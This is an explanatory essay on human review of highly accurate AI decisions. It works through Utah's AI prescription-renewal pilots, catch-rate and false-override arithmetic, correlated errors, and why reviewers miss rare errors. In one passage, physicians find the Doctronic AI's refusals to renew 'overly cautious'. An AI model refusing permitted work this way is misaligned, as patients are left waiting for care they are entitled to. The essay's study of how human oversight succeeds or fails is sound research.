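# Should a human review every decision of a highly accurate AI system, and what do overrides do to outcomes?

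## What it means for a human to review an AI's decisions

Human review of AI decisions is a safeguard in which a person checks an automated system's decision before it takes effect and either accepts or changes it. Researchers and policymakers have often recommended it for high-stakes work such as lending, hiring and health care, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2024), on the assumption that people can correct the system's failures. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 99 times in 100. A person who checks all 100 answers may find the wrong one, but may also miss it or change some of the 99 that were right.

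Utah is testing AI prescribing under human review that decreases in phases. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians check every renewal afterwards, and from then on they check 5–10% each month. Legion, another company in the state, renews psychiatric medicines on a similar plan, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's system to agree with physicians more than 98% of the time in the first phase and more than 99% in the second. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes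 a shorter schedule for the newest pilot, an acne app called Nolla: 100 patients with approval beforehand, 400 with weekly review afterwards, then monthly spot-checks of at least 10%.

So Utah treats review of every decision as a kind of probation. This is a reasonable way to learn how often physicians and the system agree, but it doesn't show who was right when they disagreed. Without knowing that, we can't tell whether the physicians' checks improved the renewals.

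### Four arrangements

People usually discuss all this under the phrase "human in the loop", which covers too much. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a typical definition, on which a human has input into the decision process "at some level", and dismisses it as too vague to mean anything in practice. Four arrangements are worth keeping apart:

- The human decides with AI advice. A radiologist reads a mammogram on which software has flagged likely abnormalities, and decides whether to order follow-up tests.
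- The human approves each AI decision before it takes effect. A car proposes a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm it.
- The AI acts while a human watches and can interrupt. The same car picks its own route around traffic, and the driver can overrule it.
- The AI acts and someone checks a sample afterwards. Doctronic's renewals will run this way once the pilot reaches its last phase.

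The mammogram and the car come from *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which sorts such cases by what happens if the person does nothing. If the system needs approval, nothing happens, and the person is a "gate". If the person only watches, the decision goes ahead, and the person is a "switch", able to redirect the process but not necessary for it to run. An older scale of automation levels places these two side by side, as if they differed slightly in degree. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between them. This seems right, because somebody will notice when work stops for lack of an approver, while a watcher's absence has no visible effect until an error gets through.

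Sampling differs again, because the review happens after the decision has taken effect. A physician's findings from a monthly sample can change the system's settings and so its later decisions, but the patient has already collected the pills. A review can be slow and still come before the decision takes effect, as when a clinic holds a week's renewals until someone has gone through the batch.

Whether a person takes advice from an AI system or approves its decision, nothing happens until the person signs off, so the two can look identical from outside. They differ in how the person reaches a judgment. One physician might read the patient's history, form a view and compare it with the system's output, while another reads only the system's summary and finds it plausible. Baum and Laux treat whether people form their judgment independently of the machine or through it as a separate dimension,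 and point out that the value of a human check often depends on it.

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or making payments. Many agents also rely on approval, stopping along the way to ask the user for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) observes that this makes one person both user and overseer, and that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight.

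Each arrangement tends to fail in its own way. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval gives the strongest control but is slow and turns into rubber-stamping at high volume, watching depends on vigilance that fades, and review of aggregate performance scales well but finds harm to individuals late. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a gate people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". For outcomes, this is literally true when a reviewer approves everything, because the final decisions are the same as those the AI would have made alone, but they take longer.

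From here on, *review* means that a human looks at an AI decision before it takes effect and may accept or change it. An *override* occurs when the reviewer replaces or blocks the AI's decision. A radiologist who decides against the software's advice counts as overriding it.

### The four results of a review

A person reviewing an AI's decisions can accept a right decision, override a wrong one, override a right one, or accept a wrong one. For a yes-or-no question, the final answer is correct only in the first two cases.

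Schoeffer and colleagues use an example to show why the override rate is a poor measure of a reviewer's effect on accuracy. An AI makes ten decisions and gets seven right, and the reviewer overrides three of the ten. If all three were wrong, the final score is ten out of ten. If two were wrong, it is eight; if one was, six; and if none were, four. The override rate is 30% in all four cases, so a manager who sees only that rate cannot tell whether the reviewer corrected the AI's mistakes or added new ones.

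Two other rates distinguish them. The *catch rate*, *h*, is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that the reviewer overrides. The *false override rate*, *f*, is the share of the AI's right decisions that the reviewer overrides. In the version that ends with eight correct answers, the reviewer overrode two of the three wrong decisions and one of the seven right ones, so *h* is about 67% and *f* about 14%.

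Real figures are usually less flattering. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Per 100 pieces of advice, the results came out like this:

| | Participant accepted | Participant overrode |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right (75) | 54.2 | 20.8 |
| Advice was wrong (25) | 15.3 | 9.7 |

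The catch rate is 9.7 out of 25, or about 39%, and the false override rate is 20.8 out of 75, or about 28%. The participants could partly tell good advice from bad, since they overrode bad advice at a higher rate, but their overrides still lost more right answers than they gained. If every override of wrong advice produced a right answer, they ended with about 64 right answers in 100, against 75 for the AI alone.

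The two rates have different denominators, and with a very accurate system the denominators are wildly unequal. Take 100,000 yes-or-no decisions of which the system gets 1% wrong. One percentage point of catch rate is then worth 10 decisions, and one percentage point of false override rate costs 990. (How many times larger *h* must be than *f* for review to pay is the subject of the next section.)

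Some researchers ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, so they sort the results differently. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), "over-reliance" means giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. A person who was wrong from the start and then agreed with a wrong AI does not count as over-reliant, although the error still goes through. The catch rate treats both cases as misses. In practice, an organisation has a log of its overrides but no list of the errors its reviewers accepted, so it can't compute *h* without thoroughly rechecking some accepted decisions.

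### What "99% accurate" leaves out

Calculating both rates requires knowing which decisions were wrong. Measuring a system's accuracy requires the same knowledge, so a claim that it is 99% accurate is less certain than it sounds.

A system's accuracy depends partly on the mix of cases it handles. Suppose a system gets 99.5% of routine cases right and 90% of complicated ones. If one case in twenty is complicated, it is right 99% of the time. In a clinic where one case in five is complicated, the same system is right 97.6% of the time. In an extreme case, if one patient in 100 has a disease, a program that answers "no" to everyone is 99% accurate but finds nobody who has it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations.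 In the other 28%, the AI declined and passed the case on, and physicians agreed only 69% of the time. Physicians therefore agreed with the AI in about 85% of all cases, but the same software would have had a lower agreement rate in a population with more complicated prescriptions.

The figure also gives every error the same weight, although a thousand errors in 100,000 decisions could be a thousand needless phone calls or a thousand missed tumours. When physicians disagreed with Doctronic's refusals, they found them "overly cautious". Such a refusal makes a patient wait, whereas a wrongly renewed drug can do harm. Doctronic therefore also had to account for each disagreement individually. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page on the pilot, states that the cases Doctronic reported ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate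 risk", by the company's own ratings. Still, anyone deciding whether a person should check every renewal needs this list of cases at least as much as the percentage.

A test result describes only cases like those in the test, and conditions can change afterward. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Liu and others that found significant differences in performance between data that resembled the training data and data that did not. A new drug or a new kind of applicant can therefore affect performance even if nobody changes the system. AI agents are hard to test even before conditions change, because developers build them to work without step-by-step instructions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that no test before release can therefore cover every sequence of actions an agent might take.

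Accuracy presupposes a right answer, but physicians can disagree about what it is. In the Doctronic pilot, when a physician held back a renewal to ask for more information, a second physician reviewed the case and usually disagreed with the first. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician thought so raises the figure from 91% to 97%, and arguably neither number is the system's accuracy. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slide presentation to the medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. At that point agreement is no longer a useful measure, because a system that was better than the physicians would look wrong whenever a physician made a mistake.

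An AI's measured accuracy also depends on which question it is scored on. In an earlier study by Doctronic itself, described by Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99% of urgent-care cases, but its diagnosis matched in only four out of five. A seller would presumably advertise the higher figure. Accuracy is even harder to measure for long texts and computer code, which often have no single correct version to compare with. Hiring decisions are also hard to check, because an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

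The invented example of 100,000 decisions is still useful. It isolates the effect of review by assuming that there are 1,000 errors and that someone knows which decisions are wrong. In practice, both assumptions need checking.

### Two intuitions, both wrong as general rules

Many people feel that human review can only help, and the standard example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel whose warning system reported five incoming American missiles in 1983. He correctly judged the alarm false, partly because five missiles were implausibly few for an attack. The system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* retells the case and warns against extrapolating from a sample of one. The case also falls in only one cell of the table above, where a human overrides a wrong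 decision, and cases where a human overrides a right decision rarely become well known.

Human overrides can make decisions less accurate. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports an experiment in which people tried to detect lies with the help of a model that was about 90% accurate. They were right 76% of the time, but would have scored about 89% if they had accepted every prediction. If an AI is always right, any override makes things worse. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that reviewers who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones never raise expected accuracy above the AI's own, however many they override. With a 99% accurate system, a reviewer who overrides 5% of decisions at random lowers accuracy to about 94%.

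A reviewer who is less accurate than an AI system overall may still improve its decisions. Suppose the system is right 99% of the time and a physician 95%. The physician's figure is an average over all cases, but the value of the review depends on how the physician does on the 1% that the system gets wrong. The physician may do well on those cases, perhaps because they know something that the system was never given.

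Even without special knowledge, a weaker judge can add accuracy if the errors are independent. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses a scheme in which a person and an AI answer separately, and a second person breaks the tie when they disagree. Write $p$ for the accuracy of each human and $a$ for that of the AI. The final answer is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if exactly one of them is and the tie-breaker is right too:

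$$pa + p(1-a)p + (1-p)ap$$

With $a$ = 99% and $p$ = 95%, this comes to about 99.7%, so two people who are each less accurate than the AI remove around two-thirds of its errors. With $p$ = 80%, it comes to 95.7%, more than four times the AI's original error rate. The calculation assumes that the people's and the AI's errors are independent and that neither person sees the AI's answer before giving their own, which is not how most review works.

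## The arithmetic of overriding a system that is nearly always right

An ordinary review has no second person to break ties. For yes-or-no questions, its effect on accuracy depends on only three numbers: the AI's accuracy $a$, the catch rate $h$ and the false override rate $f$. The AI gets a share $1-a$ of its decisions wrong, and overriding a wrong yes or no always gives the right answer, so the review repairs $(1-a)h$ of all decisions. It also spoils $af$ of them. The change in accuracy is

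$$(1-a)h - af$$

This is positive only if

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The right-hand side is the *break-even ratio*, which tells us how many times larger the catch rate must be than the false override rate for review to leave accuracy unchanged. It is simply the number of right decisions the AI makes for each wrong one, and it climbs steeply as the AI gets better. The last column below assumes an invented reviewer who catches half of all errors:

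| AI accuracy | Errors in 100,000 decisions | Break-even ratio | Highest false override rate this reviewer can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | 9 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 99 | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 999 | 0.05% |

With a 99.9% accurate system, this reviewer can wrongly override only about one in 2,000 right decisions before the overrides add more errors than they fix. A catch rate therefore doesn't show whether review helps unless the false override rate is reported with it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) makes the same point about error detection: if false alarms aren't penalized, a checker can detect every error by rejecting everything.

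A reviewer who improves accuracy can also override only a limited share of decisions. If the AI is 99% accurate, at most 1% of all decisions can be correct overrides, and the wrong overrides must be fewer than the correct ones, so total overrides must stay below 2%. Schoeffer and colleagues prove the general version: if the AI's accuracy is $a$, a reviewer who accepts less than $2a-1$ of its decisions always lowers accuracy. An organisation with a decent estimate of $a$ can apply this test to its override log without knowing which overrides were right. If its reviewers override 3% of the decisions of a 99% accurate system, they have lowered accuracy by at least one percentage point. A reviewer can pass the test and still lower accuracy, for example by overriding 1% of decisions when the AI was right on all of them.

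When a question has more than two possible answers, such as what dose of a drug to give, a reviewer can spot a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one. Let $r$ be the share of caught errors that the reviewer replaces with the right answer. The change in accuracy becomes $(1-a)hr - af$, and the break-even ratio rises to $a/((1-a)r)$. If the reviewer gives the right dose for half of the caught errors, the ratio for a 99% accurate system is 198.

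### Catching half the errors at a net loss

In an invented example, an AI system makes 100,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 1,000 wrong. A human reviews them all, catches half of the errors and overrides only 1% of the right decisions. The review corrects 500 decisions and spoils 990, a net loss of 490, so accuracy falls from 99% to about 98.5%. Only 500 of the 1,490 overrides, about a third, are right.

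The same reviewer would be very useful with a weaker system. At 90% accuracy, they would correct 5,000 decisions and spoil 900. The net gain shrinks as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right decisions to spoil. It reaches zero at about 98% accuracy, and at 99.9% the reviewer spoils 949 more decisions than they correct. These figures assume a constant catch rate, but in practice the rate also tends to change when errors become rare. An organisation that tested its review process on one model therefore can't assume that the process will help with a more accurate one.

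### When some errors matter more

The calculation so far counts a missed error and a spoiled right decision as equally bad. Call their costs $C_m$ and $C_s$. Before we count the reviewer's time, review pays if

$$(1-a)h\,C_m > af\,C_s$$

In the example, review is worthwhile if 500 missed errors would do more harm than 990 spoiled correct decisions, which means a missed error must be more than 1.98 times as harmful as a spoiled correct decision. That isn't a large difference, since a wrongly renewed drug could easily be twice as bad as a needless phone call to the patient.

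A single severe error can justify review even when review spoils more decisions than it corrects. Suppose that 999 of the 1,000 errors do no more harm than a spoiled decision, which leads to one needless phone call, while the remaining error would permanently injure a patient. The reviewer has an even chance of catching that error. On average, review prevents harm equal to half of 999 phone calls plus half the harm of the injury, and it causes harm equal to 990 calls. It breaks even if the injury is as bad as 981 phone calls. Most people would say that the injury is far worse, so one dangerous renewal in 100,000 is enough to justify the 990 spoiled decisions.

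This result assumes that the reviewer catches the dangerous error as reliably as the trivial ones, though it may well be harder to see. It also assumes that wrong overrides never cause severe harm, but a physician who mistakenly blocks a heart patient's renewal can injure the patient. If wrong overrides cause severe harm as often as the AI's own errors do, the two kinds of mistake are again equally harmful on average, and review does more harm than good.

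The time a review takes can reverse the conclusion again. If the phone call costs 50 dollars and the injury 500,000 (again, invented figures), the review is worth about 225,000 dollars, or 2.25 dollars per decision. A physician who earns 120 dollars an hour and spends two minutes on each renewal costs 4 dollars per decision, so the review costs more than it saves. At one minute each, it would save slightly more than it costs, but only if the physician caught as many errors in half the time and the delay cost each patient less than 25 cents. All 100,000 patients wait for the review, including the large majority whose renewals nobody changes.

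A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct, but the reviewer still has to read every decision, and keeping reviewers attentive may cost more. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon showing that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. The number of decisions can also grow. In an example from the same paper, AI-assisted development triples the number of applications an agency receives. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by 50%.

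### Different errors and shared errors

Two hypothetical reviewers check the 100,000 decisions. A physician is right 95% of the time, and her errors are independent of the AI's, so on her own she would give the right answer in 950 of the 1,000 cases that the AI gets wrong. A specialist is right 99.1% of the time, but he learned from the same textbooks as the AI and reads the same records, and all 900 of his errors are among the AI's 1,000. He can correct only the other 100, so the physician could correct far more of the AI's errors even though she makes more than five times as many mistakes as he does.

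The physician is also more dangerous than the specialist, who would never change a correct answer to a wrong one. The physician would disagree with the AI in 4,950 cases where it is right, and if she overrode it every time they disagreed, the final accuracy would be her own 95%. To make use of what she knows, she has to work out which of her 5,900 disagreements with the AI are the 950 where she is right.

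Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured both sides of this trade-off. They had 416 people judge 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and took the most common answer of three people for each item. These committees were right 62.5% of the time, and Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, was right 65.3% of the time. The committee was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, while the reverse was true on 15.5%. If the committees' answers had always replaced Sonnet's, accuracy would have gained 12.7 points from corrected errors and lost 15.5 points from new ones, a net loss of 2.8 points.

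Someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the model would have been right on 78.0% of the items. Shi and colleagues tried to get some of this gain automatically by choosing between the two answers based on how confident the person and the model were. Across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for each set-up scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. So the person's answers could have corrected many of the model's errors, but confidence was a poor way to identify which ones.

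They also measured how far errors coincided. On a scale where 0 means that two judges err independently and 1 that they err on exactly the same items, people and models scored 0.41, and Sonnet and Google's Gemini scored 0.60. A person therefore brings more that is new to the check than a second AI does, at least on these tasks. But 0.41 is still a lot of overlap. The chance that both are wrong is

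$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_H e_A + \rho\sqrt{e_H(1-e_H)\,e_A(1-e_A)}$$

where $e_H$ and $e_A$ are the error rates of the person and the AI, and $\rho$ is the correlation. With a 95% accurate physician and a 99% accurate AI, a correlation of 0.41 would leave her right on only about 61 of the AI's 1,000 errors, instead of 950. (With error rates this unequal, the correlation can't go above about 0.44, so 0.41 is nearly complete overlap.) Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that models found hard, so their figure may not carry over to a system that is right 99% of the time. It does show that a physician's accuracy by itself tells us very little about her value as a reviewer.

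Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, prove that when the correlation between two judges' errors is above some level, no rule for combining their answers and confidence can beat the better judge. They add that nearly perfect judges need almost independent errors for a combination to help. I would not use their formula to set a threshold for 99% accurate systems, though, because it is exact only for judges who do little better than chance. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives its own conditions on error correlation and finds that current models do not naturally meet them on real forecasting questions.

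A reviewer and an AI are more likely to make different errors when the reviewer has information that the AI lacks. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, imagine a disease that one person in 1,000 has. A physician and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them is available and flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient, it is 83%, provided they rely on separate evidence, such as a bedside examination and a database of past cases. If they both looked at the same X-ray, the second flag would add very little.

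Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, study a simpler kind of override, in which a manager caps an algorithm's price. For example, if the software recommends $5.10 for a gallon of petrol and the station around the corner charges $4.80, the manager might cap the price at $5.00. They prove that such a cap usually brings no benefit if the algorithm gets ever closer to the best price as data accumulate and the manager's rule of thumb doesn't. The cap can help if the algorithm has no data on the competitor, assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, or learns from corrupted data. More data of the same kind would not fix any of these faults. This suggests asking, before hiring reviewers, what they will know that the system can't learn.

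### Why an ideal reviewer does no harm

Let $q$ be the probability that the AI's decision is wrong, given everything the reviewer knows, including the AI's answer and its track record. An override turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability $q$ and a right answer into a wrong one with probability $1-q$, so it changes expected accuracy by $2q-1$. An ideal reviewer overrides only when $q$ is above one half. Each override then raises expected accuracy and each acceptance leaves it unchanged, so review can't lower expected accuracy overall. This holds even if the reviewer is much less accurate than the AI, because an ideal reviewer with nothing to add would accept every decision.

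If a missed error and a spoiled correct decision do different amounts of harm, $C_m$ and $C_s$, the ideal reviewer overrides when $q$, the chance that the system is wrong, is above $C_s/(C_m + C_s)$. If a missed error is 19 times as bad as a spoiled decision, the reviewer should override whenever the chance of error is above 5%. These overrides may well lower accuracy, because most of them will be wrong, but they are still worth making because the few correct ones prevent more harm than the wrong ones cause.

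Amin and colleagues generalize the argument. Information can never have negative value to someone who uses it optimally, because they can always ignore it. The benefit of giving a person an AI's recommendation is therefore the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge, minus the loss from using it badly. The same reasoning applies to adding a human reviewer to an AI. The benefit of a review is the value of what the reviewer knows that the AI doesn't, minus the damage from misjudging when to override. If a review lowers accuracy, that damage must be larger than the value of the reviewer's extra knowledge.

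The running example shows how large the second term can be. Suppose the reviewer's suspicion follows a bell curve for right decisions, and the same curve shifted 2.33 standard deviations higher for wrong ones. This fits a reviewer who catches half the errors and overrides 1% of the right decisions. If the same reviewer demands stronger evidence and overrides only 0.1% of right decisions, their catch rate falls to 22%. They then correct about 222 wrong decisions and spoil 99 right ones, which turns the net loss of 490 into a net gain of 123.

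The outcome is better even though the reviewer is no better at seeing errors and now lets through 278 wrong decisions they would previously have caught. *Beyond AI advice* reaches a similar result with a model of this kind, in which a bias towards accepting the AI's advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a way to diagnose such cases by separating two kinds of loss. The first comes from relying on the AI too much or too little overall, and the second from failing to tell when the AI is the better judge. In the bell-curve example, the whole loss is of the first kind, because the reviewer ranks the cases sensibly but overrides too many of them. Stricter instructions would fix that, but they would help much less if the reviewer's suspicions had little to do with where the errors are.

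Even a careful person may find it hard to estimate $q$. The physician from earlier may know that she is right 95% of the time, but when she disagrees with the AI, she is right in only 950 of 5,900 cases, or 16%. Her 95% is an average over all cases, and the cases where she disagrees with the AI are not representative. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) generalize this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assume that each judge's confidence is accurate on average, so that judgments made with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, and prove that any fixed rule for combining such judgments will in some situations be less accurate than the least accurate judge, unless the rule essentially always follows the same judge.

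The one exception is a rule that follows one judge by default and lets the other override only when completely certain, because no further information could change a justified certainty. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that a person might be given only the task of correcting "obvious" mistakes. The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that other overrides usually do harm. Someone with records of how the person and the AI did on the same cases can learn when to trust each. Without such records, feeling 95% sure is not a good enough reason for the physician to override.

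Agreement with the AI can also mislead a reviewer. Amin and colleagues model *correlation neglect*, in which a person treats the AI's answer as independent of their own evidence when both rest partly on the same facts. A radiologist who has read an X-ray and then sees that the AI agrees may feel she has a second opinion, although the AI only read the same X-ray. In their model, this double counting can leave people with worse judgments than they would have made alone. If the AI keeps improving and people's use of it does not, the AI alone eventually does better than a person using it.

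### Designing recommendations for the person who receives them

A designer can also accept the reviewer's habits as they are and change what the AI recommends. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, split the value of a recommendation system into two parts: how good decisions would be if people followed every recommendation, and how much people add or lose by departing from them. Training an algorithm to be as accurate as possible improves only the first part.

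In a test of this, 1,083 people each made 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants. The participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the applicants for engineering jobs were good, as were 60% of those for sales jobs and 40% of those for communications jobs. Either the job or the personality type, used perfectly on its own, was enough to get 76% of the decisions right.

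People who got no recommendations were right 69.5% of the time. Those who used the most accurate algorithm were right 76.2% of the time, about as often as if they had always followed it. McLaughlin and Spiess assumed that people would hire the engineers anyway, so they designed another algorithm to give the best advice about the other applicants. It differed from the most accurate algorithm only in recommending that people reject type E applicants instead of hiring them. Given the mix of applicants in the experiment, this algorithm would have been right only 72% of the time by itself, but the people who used it were right 81.6% of the time.

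The accuracy formula explains why. The rates below follow from the shares of right decisions and of departures from the advice:

| | Most accurate algorithm | Algorithm designed for its users |
|---|---|---|
| Right if always followed | 76% | 72% |
| Right after overrides | 76.2% | 81.6% |
| Catch rate | 41% | 63% |
| False override rate | 13% | 11% |
| Catch rate ÷ false override rate | 3.2 | 5.7 |
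| Break-even ratio | 3.2 | 2.6 |

With the most accurate algorithm, people overrode almost exactly at the break-even ratio, so their correct and incorrect overrides roughly cancelled out. The redesigned algorithm made more errors, but most of the new ones were rejections of engineers, which people could easily recognise as mistakes. It also rejected a good applicant for a communications job, a mistake that was much harder to spot.

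The participants had an unusually easy task because they could look up how job and personality determined quality and were told how their algorithm worked. The numbers would also be very different for a highly accurate system. Over 100,000 decisions, a drop in accuracy from 99% to 95% would raise the number of errors from 1,000 to 5,000. A reviewer would then have to correct four fifths of those errors to restore the original accuracy, even if they never overrode a correct decision.

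A designer can avoid this loss by having the system make no recommendation in some cases. McLaughlin and Spiess derive a rule for this from records of what people decide without help. In hiring, the algorithm considers each group of applicants with similar characteristics. It recommends hiring if the ones people turned down would on average have been worth hiring, recommends rejection if the ones they hired were on average not worth it, and otherwise leaves the decision to the person. If a bad hire is worse than a missed good one, the algorithm requires stronger evidence before it recommends hiring. The rule gives the best guaranteed result under their assumptions, but the guarantee no longer holds if people are less willing to follow a recommendation when they would have been wrong without it than when they would have been right.

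## Why reviewers miss rare errors

A reviewer's catch rate, which the previous section treated as fixed, depends in practice on how often errors occur, how long the reviewer has been working, how much they trust the system, and how well they could do the job without it. A more accurate AI tends to make these conditions worse. A physician who spends two minutes on each renewal from a 99% accurate system encounters an error about once every 200 minutes, and each correct renewal in between gives them a reason to check the next one less closely.

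### Attention in uneventful work

During the Second World War, radar operators missed more submarines the longer they had been on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem by having people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in steps and occasionally moved two steps at once. They noticed fewer of these double steps after the first half hour. Lisanne Bainbridge drew on this work in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about operators of automated industrial plants. She concluded that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens.

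Her conclusion applies most directly to someone who watches an AI act and can interrupt it. A reviewer who approves decisions one at a time has an easier task, because each decision stays on the screen until they deal with it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* similarly distinguishes the fleeting signals in vigilance experiments from the images that radiologists read. A reviewer whose attention has slipped can look at a case again, but people miss rare targets even when they can look for as long as they like.

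### The low-prevalence effect

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people search simulated baggage images for a target. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Researchers call this rise in misses as targets become rarer the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found it with road hazards, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions.

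For a reviewer, the targets are the AI's errors. If reviewers missed them at the same rates as Wolfe's participants missed objects in bags, improving the AI from 90% to 99% accuracy would lower the share of errors they caught from 84% to 70%. Checking a prescription differs from searching a bag, so these figures are only an illustration. Eye-tracking studies described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* show that when targets are rare, people look at fewer of the objects in each image and decide sooner that there is nothing to find, which would be a problem in either task.

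In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that any case had been planted. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where the share with cancer was 50%.

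| | At work (about 1% cancers) | In the laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

At work, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of those 15, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader, so the signs were visible to someone who expected them. The settings differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists knew in the laboratory that they were in a study. Evans and colleagues reply that people should, if anything, try harder when they believe a real patient is waiting.

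A reader may miss more cancers because they become worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate the two. They found a large shift towards demanding more evidence and no consistent change in people's ability to tell targets from other objects. Professionals showed the shift about as strongly as novices.

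This makes the low-prevalence effect less clearly a fault. In the bell-curve example from the previous section, demanding stronger evidence improved accuracy even though the reviewer missed more errors. When errors are rare, most suspicions are false, and an ideal reviewer would become more cautious about overriding. Evans and colleagues call the response "probably adaptive" under most natural circumstances. It becomes harmful when a missed error is far worse than a false alarm, as with cancer, because the reader becomes more cautious about reporting a disease when it is rare and gives too little weight to its severity.

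The mammography results don't fit a pure change of threshold very well, though. Under the bell-curve model, a shift that raised misses from 12% to 30% should have cut false alarms from 27% to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%. With 50 healthy cases, the gap is about five mammograms, which could be chance. It could also mean that the radiologists were worse at telling cancers from healthy cases at work.

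In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched about 1,400 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. When their minds had wandered, people missed more targets but also raised more false alarms, which a higher threshold for reporting a target would not produce. Once the analysis accounted for mind wandering, the rarity of the target explained little of the remaining difference in misses.

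The researchers do not conclude that mind wandering is the whole cause, and their data give another reason for caution. The group with rare targets reported more mind wandering on displays that contained a T, but showed no clear difference on displays without one, which made up 90% of what that group saw. If long runs of displays without a T made people's minds wander, the difference should have appeared on those displays too.

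The size of the effect in people who review AI decisions is also uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found a bigger shift in experiments where participants learned after each answer whether they were right. Most reviewers get no such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the problem. Effects were also larger in smaller studies, which can happen when journals publish mainly striking results. On the other hand, Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grows as targets become rarer. Targets appeared in 2–5% of trials in most of the experiments, while a 99.9% accurate AI errs in only 0.1% of decisions, so the laboratory results may instead understate the problem.

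### Trust in a system that is usually right

Unlike people in baggage and mammography experiments without AI advice, a reviewer starts each case with an answer from a system that has nearly always been right. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews decades of research on how this affects people, much of it on pilots and simulated cockpit tasks. *Complacency* means checking an automated system too little because it has been reliable. It appears mainly when other work competes for people's attention. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and neglect evidence against it. It can lead people to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm, or to take a wrong action because the system recommended it.

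Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not remove complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias. Some reduction in checking is reasonable, since a full check of every answer may be a poor use of time when the system is right 99 times in 100 and the reviewer has other patients. But the reviewer has to decide how closely to look at an answer before knowing whether it is wrong.

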